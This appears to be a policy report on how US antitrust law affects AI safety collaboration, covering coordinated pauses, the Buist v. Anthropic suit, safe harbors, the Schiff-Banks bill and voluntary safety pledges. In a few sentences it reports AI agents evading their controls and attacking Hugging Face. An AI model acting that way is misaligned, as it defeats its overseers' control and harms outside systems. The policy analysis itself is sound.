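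Companies that write a standard can break competition law if they use it to exclude competitors. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with their supporters to keep plastic tubing out of its code. They argued that the plastic was dangerous, but a jury found against them and the Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity. Large AI developers could do something similar by writing a standard that only their own testing departments could meet.

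Rivals can also break competition law by agreeing not to do better than a standard requires. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. Daimler also took part but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had held technical meetings about a system that sprays a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Between 2009 and 2014, they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured one another that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

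For the first time, the Commission treated an agreement as a cartel even though it only limited technical development and did not fix prices or divide up customers. But the Commission accepted the companies' work at the meetings on a common opening for filling the tanks and on the quality of the fluid, because neither stopped a company from building a cleaner car.

The case gives a simple test for an AI safety standard, which is whether companies can still compete by exceeding it. They can if they agree to test each model for at least four weeks, but not if they agree to test for exactly four weeks. Agreeing not to advertise that they exceed the standard also prevents this competition.

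The carmakers' case shows that an agreement to hold back technology can be illegal even when it doesn't cover prices. That is true even though, as supporters of a pause can fairly point out, the carmakers agreed to make worse products, while developers that paused would be trying to make safer ones.

Even an agreement on a strict minimum standard can attract an antitrust investigation. In 2019 the US Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the federal government was planning. It closed the investigation early the next year without bringing a case. AI developers that wrote a standard by themselves could not point to a public body's involvement, as the carmakers could.

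### A coordinated pause

A pause is the form of collaboration that carries the most legal risk. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out the best-developed proposal: when one developer's model fails an evaluation, its rivals also pause related work. As Felstead describes the scheme, all of them stop developing and releasing similar models and publishing related research.

The scheme raises a legal problem because one company's failed test reduces what another company can develop and sell. How serious the problem is depends on why the other company stops. Alaga and Schuett consider four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the risk of each under Section 1.

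| Version | Why developers pause | What a plaintiff could point to | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, with no commitment | Nothing, unless they have secretly agreed | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | The contract | High, because a court might apply the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Matching contracts that tie each developer to the others' test results | Moderate |
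| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | Nothing, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy | None under Section 1 |

The mutual auditor is the most interesting version for a designer because no developer promises anything directly to another. But each promises the auditor to pause when a rival's model fails, and few would sign unless they expected their rivals to sign too, so a court might see the kind of common plan the Supreme Court found among the film distributors. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests and no discretion would at least give the companies an argument for being judged under the rule of reason. It would help if the auditor announced only that a certain kind of model had failed, without naming the developer or its release date.

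The features that make a pause between developers work also make the agreement behind it easy to prove, an overlap Felstead calls "the real quagmire". Developers will not trust one another to stop without a commitment, but that commitment is the agreement a plaintiff has to show. They need to notify one another so that everyone stops at the same time, and those messages would reveal what set off the pause. Verification produces records of who complied, and penalties for cheating show that the companies considered themselves bound.

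Developers could avoid leaving evidence by keeping a conditional pledge vague and making no checks, but they would then be less likely to catch a cheating rival in time, which the pledge depends on. The law therefore pushes developers towards voluntary pausing, which has a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, asked every developer to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

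The law is this strict for good reason. A company that stops training for six months saves a lot of money on computing power, and if its rivals stop too, it loses few customers. Companies that cared nothing about safety might therefore agree to a pause, and a judge could not easily tell them apart from companies that did care. The scheme's tests and thresholds help, because a group that only wanted to save money would have no reason to let an outside auditor end the pause. Even Felstead, who wants the law to make room for safety agreements, opposes a general exemption for AI developers.

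OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause has a similar problem. Felstead argues that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. The resulting arrangement might count as an agreement to restrict output. A contract with a clear trigger and a penalty for refusing to step aside would make the promise more reliable, but it would also give a plaintiff more evidence.

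### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, customers sued AI developers for the first time over an alleged agreement to pause development, though the developers had signed no such agreement. Four people filed the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are asking for triple damages, an order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial.

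The plaintiffs argue that Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September was an offer to slow down, and that the approving replies Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis posted the same day were acceptances. They say the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which makes a subscription worth less. The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns.

The plaintiffs also accept that a company may slow down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They object to companies replacing individual accountability with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut". Their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, closely follows the *Professional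 Engineers* case.

The evidence is unusual for a conspiracy case because nearly all of it is public. The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". An agreement can be illegal even if nobody hides it, so openness alone does not defeat the case. In one exchange the plaintiffs cite, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, and Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Stan reports that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's as proof that they meant to go ahead anyway.

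The case is weakest on whether there was an agreement. None of the four companies had promised the others to slow down by a certain amount, on a certain date or after a certain test, and a reply such as Musk's "Dario is right" may express only an opinion. The only firm commitment in the essay, Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, does not restrict output. The companies can argue, as the telephone companies did in *Twombly*, that each had its own reasons for what it said.

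The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. His statement is more useful to the plaintiffs than the public posts because, unlike them, it is evidence of private contact. But the plaintiffs would still have to show that the companies had discussed slowing down, since they could have been working on something lawful, such as joint tests.

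The plaintiffs also rely on the July letter in which employees of frontier developers asked governments to support tools for pacing AI development. This is weak evidence because American law generally protects competitors that jointly ask the government to act. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs themselves say they do not object to companies seeking regulation.

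The subscribers would also have to prove a loss. They sued six days after the essay, before a slowdown could have had much effect on the products they were paying for. OpenAI paused some training later that month, but it did so because its agents had evaded their controls. Anthropic announced its six-week delay on 30 November and did not make it depend on any rival. The subscribers could present the delay as the alleged agreement being carried out, but Anthropic can reply that it acted alone. Even if they won that argument, they would have to estimate how much better Claude would have been without the delay.

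By early December, nobody had reported a ruling on whether the complaint was strong enough to proceed. The parties had so far fought over SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the joint case and take its dispute to private arbitration. Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. The judge then refused to separate the company from the case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). That decision does not settle whether the companies made an agreement.

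Lawyers disagree about how much of a threat the suit poses. Legal 500 reports that Álvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, both believe companies can work together on safety without an exemption. Vinson & Elkins agrees about testing and sharing information on threats, but considers the rule of reason a fragile defence for a pact to slow innovation. The column itself argues that competition should give way when the future of humanity is at stake, and that the state, not the companies, should make that decision.

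On 12 November a group of nonprofits, including Public Citizen, made the opposite demand, suing the same four companies and Meta in San Francisco to stop the development of more advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). If the nonprofits won, the five developers would have to stop at the same time, under a court order rather than by agreement.

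## Getting legal protection for safety collaboration

Developers that want to work together on safety without risking a case like *Buist v. Anthropic* can ask for an antitrust safe harbor. American law offers several kinds. The weakest is only a statement of what federal officials are unlikely to challenge. The strongest is an act of Congress that exempts defined collaboration from competition law, even in suits by customers or state attorneys general.

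In the earlier example of a six-month pause, the developers faced $900 million in triple damages. If their lawyers put the chance of losing at 10 percent, the expected cost is $90 million. A safe harbor can reduce the chance of losing, the amount at stake, or both.

### Guidance from the federal agencies

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that some companies hesitated to warn competitors about hackers because their lawyers had told them it might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies responded with a joint statement that antitrust law was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement covers technical details such as malware signatures, not prices, customers or business plans, according to the legal site Mondaq. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, argues that the statement fits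 AI poorly because AI developers also need to tell one another about jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and about training data that somebody has tampered with.

In 2000 the agencies also issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under these, they would normally leave a collaboration alone if its members together held no more than 20 percent of any market it affected. On 11 December 2024 they withdrew the guidelines without a replacement, partly because the guidelines did not cover new technologies such as AI. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman the next month, later complained that the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", as AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* recounts.

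The leading AI developers probably lost little when the 20 percent rule was withdrawn. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would exceed 20 percent of most markets in which they compete, and the rule never covered agreements that are illegal per se. Two startups with a combined market share below 20 percent would have lost more if they were sharing the cost of a safety test. The 2014 statement on cybersecurity stayed in force.

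On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations*, asked them to restore the 20 percent rule, set a higher limit of 25 percent for joint research, and protect the sharing of information about cyber threats. The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for a safe harbor covering AI safety as well as security, including everyday failures such as false answers. It also quoted Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, who would deny protection to agreements on price or output, rules that shut out competitors without a technical reason, and exchanges of commercial secrets that the joint work does not need.

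The comment period closed in May, and by July the agencies had issued nothing. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering updating the 2014 statement for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

Guidance is quick to issue and easy to correct, but it only describes what the two agencies intend to do. It cannot make an illegal agreement legal, and customers and state attorneys general can still sue. Judges may find the agencies' view persuasive, so guidance might cut the lawyers' 10 percent estimate to 5 percent, but it would not change the $900 million.

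### A letter about one plan

A company can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. In July 2020 the Justice Department told Avanci, which licenses many companies' patents as a package, that its plan for 5G patents was "unlikely to harm competition". One reason was that patent owners could still sell licences separately.

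A letter would suit a project such as a joint test of unreleased models. The developers could describe who runs the test, what each company learns and how its product staff are kept from seeing the results, and the department could object before anyone broke the law. But the department can change its mind, and a letter does not bind private plaintiffs or states. The developers would also have to reveal their plan, because the department normally publishes both the request and its answer.

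The other drawback is delay. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that letters and advisory opinions often take months, while a newly discovered flaw may need attention within days.

### Joint research and standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives more protection because it limits what a plaintiff can win. Companies that sign a written agreement for joint research, testing or production can notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days. Courts must then judge the venture under the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, not three times that amount. Both rules apply under state antitrust law too. The act also covers organizations that write technical standards, but not their member companies.

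If a joint testing project cost customers $300 million and the developers lost the resulting lawsuit, they would owe $300 million instead of $900 million, plus interest and legal fees. If they had a 10 percent chance of losing, their expected damages would fall from $90 million to $30 million. No official has to approve the project, but plaintiffs can still sue and win.

This act would give a pause little protection. It generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research or the sale of products developed outside the venture, and a pause restricts both. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore calls the protection for pacing only partial. The act also suits planned projects better than urgent ones, since researchers who discover a dangerous flaw will not want to negotiate a contract before calling a rival.

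### Voluntary agreements for national defence

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets competitors carry out an agreement that the president, or an agency acting for him, has started in consultation with the industry. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must then find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive arrangement would do. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* adds that the government must ordinarily publish the agreement and report on it to Congress every year.

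Companies that keep to the agreement have a defence against private and government antitrust suits, including suits under similar state laws. They lose it if they go beyond the agreed terms or set out to violate antitrust law. No court has published a decision on the scope of this defence.

President Trump has used Section 708 twice in his second term. In June 2026 he authorized agreements among munitions makers, and his administration has also let nuclear-fuel companies plan new capacity together. Both uses were meant to increase production. An agreement to produce less could also qualify in principle, for example if developers released models with strong hacking abilities to defenders first. But a general slowdown would need Trump's support, and he has rejected the idea.

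### An act of Congress

Congress can exempt a defined activity from antitrust law, as it did for cybersecurity in 2015, twenty months after the agencies' joint statement. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging certain information about cyber threats or helping one another deal with them. According to Just Security, the act may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the law far clearer. It covers only attacks on computer systems, so it does not protect companies that share information about a model that can help design a biological virus.

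| Instrument | Who grants it | What it can cover | Private suits | State attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | The Justice Department and the FTC | Types of conduct the agencies consider lawful | Can continue | Can continue |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department | One described plan | Can continue | Can continue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Nobody; the companies file a notice | Joint research, testing and production, and standards bodies | Can continue, for actual losses only | Same limits |
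| Defense Production Act agreement | The president and the attorney general | Whatever the approved agreement contains | Fail if the companies kept to the agreement | Same defence |
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Whatever the act lists | Fail if the exemption applies | Depends on whether the act covers state law |

### The Schiff-Banks bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar exemption for AI, with companion sponsors from both parties in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* applies when AI, at any stage from development to release, could do at least one of the following:

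- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or be developed by them, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure on a scale that endangers security or public health
- substantially weaken the ability of its developer, its users or the government to monitor it, control it or shut it down
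- improve itself, or help other AI improve, so that one of these dangers becomes a substantial risk
- be open to intruders who could cause such harm or who work for one of the four countries.

The bill does not list bias, false answers or lost jobs, so it is narrower than the safe harbor the Competitive Enterprise Institute wanted.

Private organizations could exchange information or help with these risks, including software, data and staff. A startup or an outside evaluator would have the same protection as OpenAI. The recipient would have to use what it received for security and set up reasonable controls against other uses. If Anthropic lent Google a researcher to study a jailbreak, for example, Google would need to keep her away from people planning its products.

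A separate clause, omitted from accounts that describe the bill as protection for sharing information, goes much further. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI if their exclusive purpose was to reduce one of the listed risks. Before starting, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice of the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not have to wait for its approval. The clause could cover a pact to wait 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, if the companies could link the pact to one of the listed risks.

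The bill's protection for sharing information would not cover fixing prices, dividing up markets, monopolizing, boycotting anyone or exchanging data on prices and costs. But these exclusions apply only to the clause on sharing, not to the clause on delays. The main limit on an agreement to delay would be the requirement of an exclusive purpose, which allows no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve any other aim.

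A company that claims the exemption has to prove that it acted in good faith and for the purpose the exemption covers. This protects customers, but a company might have to go through most of a lawsuit before it could use its protection. Its opponents in court would point out that a pause also saves money on computing power. The exemption extends to state antitrust law where that law is consistent with federal law, but it would probably not stop other kinds of claims, such as the public-nuisance suit that nonprofits filed in November.

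The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove their purpose, or if their agreement was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Private plaintiffs could also sue over anything outside the exemption, but they might never learn of a delay, because the notices would be secret. The Just Security article concludes that abuse is highly unlikely, and discloses that its writers' organization, the Law Reform Institute, advised the sponsors. This conclusion seems overconfident about the clause on delays, which sets no time limit and requires no outside test of the danger. If the Justice Department did nothing, a group of leading developers could continue a pause indefinitely without the public knowing.

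Supporters tried to pass the exemption as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always enacts. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. On 15 September Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that the Schiff-Banks bill had become part of the defence bill (Asianet Newsable). Negotiators from the two chambers were still working on the final text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. On 1 December Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still pressing to add limits on chip exports.

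As of early December, the exemption was not law, and it was undecided whether the final bill would include it. If it does not pass, its sponsors will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

### The request for a waiver

In 2023, Anthropic told a government inquiry that regulators should issue guidance on which safety coordination antitrust law permits. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, went further in September 2026, requesting a "narrow waiver" for "certain kinds of safety conversations", as The Indian Express reported. His essay on pacing also suggested limits that developers might agree on, including how much computing power they use for training and how far they let AI improve AI, according to Holland & Knight. Amodei acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging".

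OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane, publicly took a different position, saying on 15 September that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need a waiver. He compared them to cooperation between airlines. Bloomberg's account suggests that the talks were about safety work, not slowing development, which would explain why Lehane was less worried than Amodei.

Two days later Woodward said that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one. But on 7 October Koenig (2026) reported, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

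Ferguson is the most prominent opponent. Speaking for himself on 15 September, he said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. An exemption by itself might help newcomers, who could catch up while the leaders waited. But combined with rules that only rich companies can afford, it could let the leaders slow down without fear of losing their position. According to AI Central, this could also happen because a company that helps set a safety threshold influences when a rival's model may pass it. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

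Other critics think that existing law is enough. Kanter argues that it does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, said that existing laws deal with dangerous or untested products. They are not ideal judges of whether companies have enough guidance, because the agencies they led withdrew the guidelines from 2000. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes structured safety talks instead.

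Felstead and the developers answer that a company's lawyers need to know in advance what the law allows. A lawyer gets little credit for approving a harmless exchange but may cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars by approving an illegal one, so refusing is safer.

The two sides are mostly talking about different activities. Kanter and Lehane have a strong case when developers warn one another about an attack or discuss how to test a model. Such work is probably lawful already, and guidance would be enough to reassure most lawyers. Amodei is right that an agreement on the pace of development is different, because it limits what customers can buy and the *Professional Engineers* case makes it hard to defend on safety grounds. Guidance cannot change that, so developers that want to agree on pace need a Defense Production Act agreement or a new law. Ferguson's suspicion also applies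 most strongly to agreements on pace, since a cartel would want one.

Most of the antitrust specialists surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption by Congress but would welcome guidance or quickly issued review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the respondents, so the survey is better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

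### Whether the law has stopped anything

The best evidence that antitrust concerns limit safety collaboration involves distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. Each company sees only part of the activity, so they could detect more by comparing suspicious accounts and patterns of questions. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all.

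This case identifies a specific collaboration and a specific gap in legal protection, but the evidence has limits. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation, so the law had not stopped the whole effort. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption and have a commercial reason to stop others from copying their products. The Schiff-Banks bill might not fully solve the problem, because if the developers agreed to ban the same customers, a court might call it a boycott, which the clause on sharing does not protect.

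The rest of the evidence is weaker. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI predicted that cautious company lawyers would block most cooperation between employees of rival developers, and Just Security reports that employees often say the same off the record. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only public ones. Antitrust law may be one reason, but each company also had trade secrets to protect. Just Security also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

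None of the developers had requested a meeting with Woodward by mid-September, which also counts against them because requesting one takes little effort. Collaborations that never happen leave few records, so better evidence would have to come from the developers. They could give Congress a list of projects that their lawyers had rejected, with the date and legal reason for each. If some of those projects went ahead after the agencies issued guidance, the law had probably been the obstacle. Otherwise, the companies probably had other reasons.

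### Terms for a narrow safe harbor

A safe harbor should be easy to use for warnings and hard to use for delays, because delays are far more useful to a cartel. The following terms would do this while keeping the Schiff-Banks bill's list of dangers:

1. Developers may share attack methods, suspicious accounts, accident reports and test results without asking anyone. They may not share prices, release dates or training plans, and they keep a record of each exchange for three years.
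2. Developers may test unreleased models together if an outside evaluator runs the tests and tells each company only about hazards, not about how capable its rival's model is.
3. Developers may agree on a delay only after an outside evaluator has confirmed a listed danger. The delay can start as soon as they notify the Justice Department, but it ends after 14 days unless the department approves it.
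4. An approved delay lasts at most 60 days. Each renewal needs a new test by the evaluator and a new approval.
5. The department publishes the names of the participants, the type of danger and the end date. It keeps secret any technical details that would help an attacker.
6. Any developer can join on the same terms. Members may not penalize outsiders, and each member remains free to take more care than the agreement requires.
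7. Within these terms, the companies are safe from federal, state and private antitrust suits. Outside them, they face triple damages as before.
8. The law expires after three years unless Congress renews it.

The 14-day start lets companies react to an emergency, and the approval requirement stops them from making a short delay permanent. But a government that opposes any slowdown could reject a badly needed delay. The department should therefore have to publish its reasons, and the companies should be able to appeal to a court within days.

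The clearest sign that developers are using a safe harbor to collude is a delay that continues after the danger has passed. Suppose three developers hold back their models because the models can help make a virus. In March the evaluator reports that new safeguards work, but none of the three releases anything until June, and all of them cut spending on training and safety in the meantime. In a real safety pause, each developer should be eager to release as soon as its model passes. If none of them is in a hurry, they are probably enjoying the break from competition, and the Justice Department should demand their messages.

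## Shared safety floors set by voluntary pledge

Rival developers can probably promise the same minimum standard of care without an antitrust exemption, provided each stays free to exceed it. Governments have arranged three such pledges since 2023. Pledges are quicker to agree on than laws, and one of the three included Chinese companies that American law could hardly have reached. But most of the evidence on whether signatories kept their pledges concerns documents they published. Developers have only begun to give outsiders enough access to check what they actually do since September 2026.

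### How a common pledge could weaken a race

In the invented race, a developer gains nothing by cheating on a careful rival once the expected penalty exceeds 5.5. The losses from breaking a pledge work the same way. Suppose a developer caught breaking its pledge would lose 20 in customers, recruits and political goodwill. If the chance of being caught is one in four, the expected loss is 5 and the developer still gains by cheating. If the chance is one in two, the expected loss is 10, which is enough to deter cheating if the developer also trusts its rival to be careful. An outside checker can help by making exposure more likely and by giving each developer a reason to trust the other.

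Without a checker, a signature is weak evidence of good intentions, because a company that planned to cheat would sign too.

The people who draft a pledge have to decide who should sign it. In the invented race, one fast outsider raised a signatory's gain from cheating from 5.5 to 19.1, so leaving out a strong competitor is dangerous. But a pledge that everyone will sign tends to require only what the least willing company will accept.

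Drafters also have to decide how specific the duty should be. A promise to test models thoroughly rules out almost nothing, while a minimum of four weeks of testing per model is easy to check but may be too short for a dangerous model and needlessly long for a harmless one. Drafters can avoid some of this problem by fixing the procedure and the deadline in the pledge and leaving the technical thresholds to a document that experts update.

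The company, researchers who read what it publishes, or an auditor with access to its systems can check whether it has kept a pledge. A company that breaks a pledge can lose its reputation, its membership of a group, a government contract or money it deposited in advance. All three pledges relied mainly on reputation. In the United States, a company that falsely tells customers it has kept a pledge could also face a deception case, but only if the pledge was specific enough for the claim to be false.

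### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

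The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model already on the market, so they did not apply to a new model that only matched GPT-4. This spared small developers some work, but it also exempted companies that were catching up. Those companies may be the most tempted to take risks, if they behave like the players in the race experiment.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and four joined later. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or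 deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below these thresholds.

Of the three pledges, only the Seoul commitments include an explicit promise to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards, so two signatories can keep the promise while accepting very different risks.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. The companies promised four layers of control:

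1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

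The signatories also agreed to meet to develop common standards, and they wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology changes.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", though it created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

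| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies, later 20, from several continents | 6 American companies |
| Most specific duty | Internal and external testing before release | A published framework with risk thresholds by February 2025 | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee |
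| Who checks | Nobody named | Nobody named | An auditor that each company chooses |
| Cost of a breach | Reputation | Reputation | Reputation, and perhaps the administration's displeasure |

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord "a significant positive step" because the leaders of every major American developer had accepted several layers of review. His argument has some merit, since his company and Dario Amodei's both signed even though the two men disagree about slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

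On 3 December members of Trump's AI task force met the companies and agreed on the following dates, according to a Reuters report on the news site CNA. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

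These dates make it easier to judge the Accord, because from January anybody can ask a company to name its auditor. But each company sets its own standards. If Google requires two independent tests before a model gets internet access and Meta requires one, both may have met the milestone, and Google still has a reason to drop its second test. The companies would have a shared floor only if they used their joint meetings to agree on a minimum. The order of the dates is also awkward, since a company must hire its auditor a month before the standards the auditor will apply are due.

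The Accord remains "nonbinding", according to the news site Semafor (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), but the administration can still put pressure on the companies. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). A company that wants government contracts or export permits might take that warning seriously, but nobody has specified what would happen if a company missed a deadline.

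### How far companies kept the earlier pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The researchers broke each commitment into specific practices and looked for public evidence that each company followed them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

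A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company that scored zero might still protect its weights, since it has good reasons not to reveal its defences to thieves. But rivals and the public cannot tell whether it does, so the promise does little to build trust.

The Seoul commitments are easier to assess because they had a deadline. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with published frameworks. All 12 had signed at Seoul or joined later, so 8 of the 20 signatories were not on the list. One of the 12, xAI, had published only a draft. It promised a revised version within three months and took about six.

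Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before they signed, so the pledge changed the behaviour of at most nine companies. Several of those nine, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, published theirs in the weeks before the Paris summit, which is good evidence that a deadline can get companies to publish a framework.

The companies' frameworks were often weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the 12 frameworks with risk management in other dangerous industries, using 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would score 52 percent. Companies could therefore raise the safety floor considerably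 by copying one another, but competition had not led them to do so.

Broader scorecards give similar results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 graded eight developers on their safety practices, partly through a voluntary questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and no other company got higher than a D. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, but a panel of outside experts did the grading.

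### Why disclosure is not conduct

All of these scores depend mostly on what companies disclose. A company can raise its score by publishing a better document, even if its engineers work as before, and a careful company that publishes little will score badly. A high score also does not guarantee safe conduct. OpenAI scored highest on the 2023 commitments, but its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. That one accident does not show that OpenAI was less careful than its rivals, and the company probably disclosed more about the attack than many others would have.

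A company can also keep a pledge by changing the pledge's requirements. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to define AI Safety Level 4 in advance. The main page listing changes to its safety policy did not mention this, and readers had to open a linked document that marked the edits to find it, as Obsolete reported. The Seoul commitments allow such changes because each signatory writes and revises its own framework. Anyone who scores only the current version will miss earlier changes.

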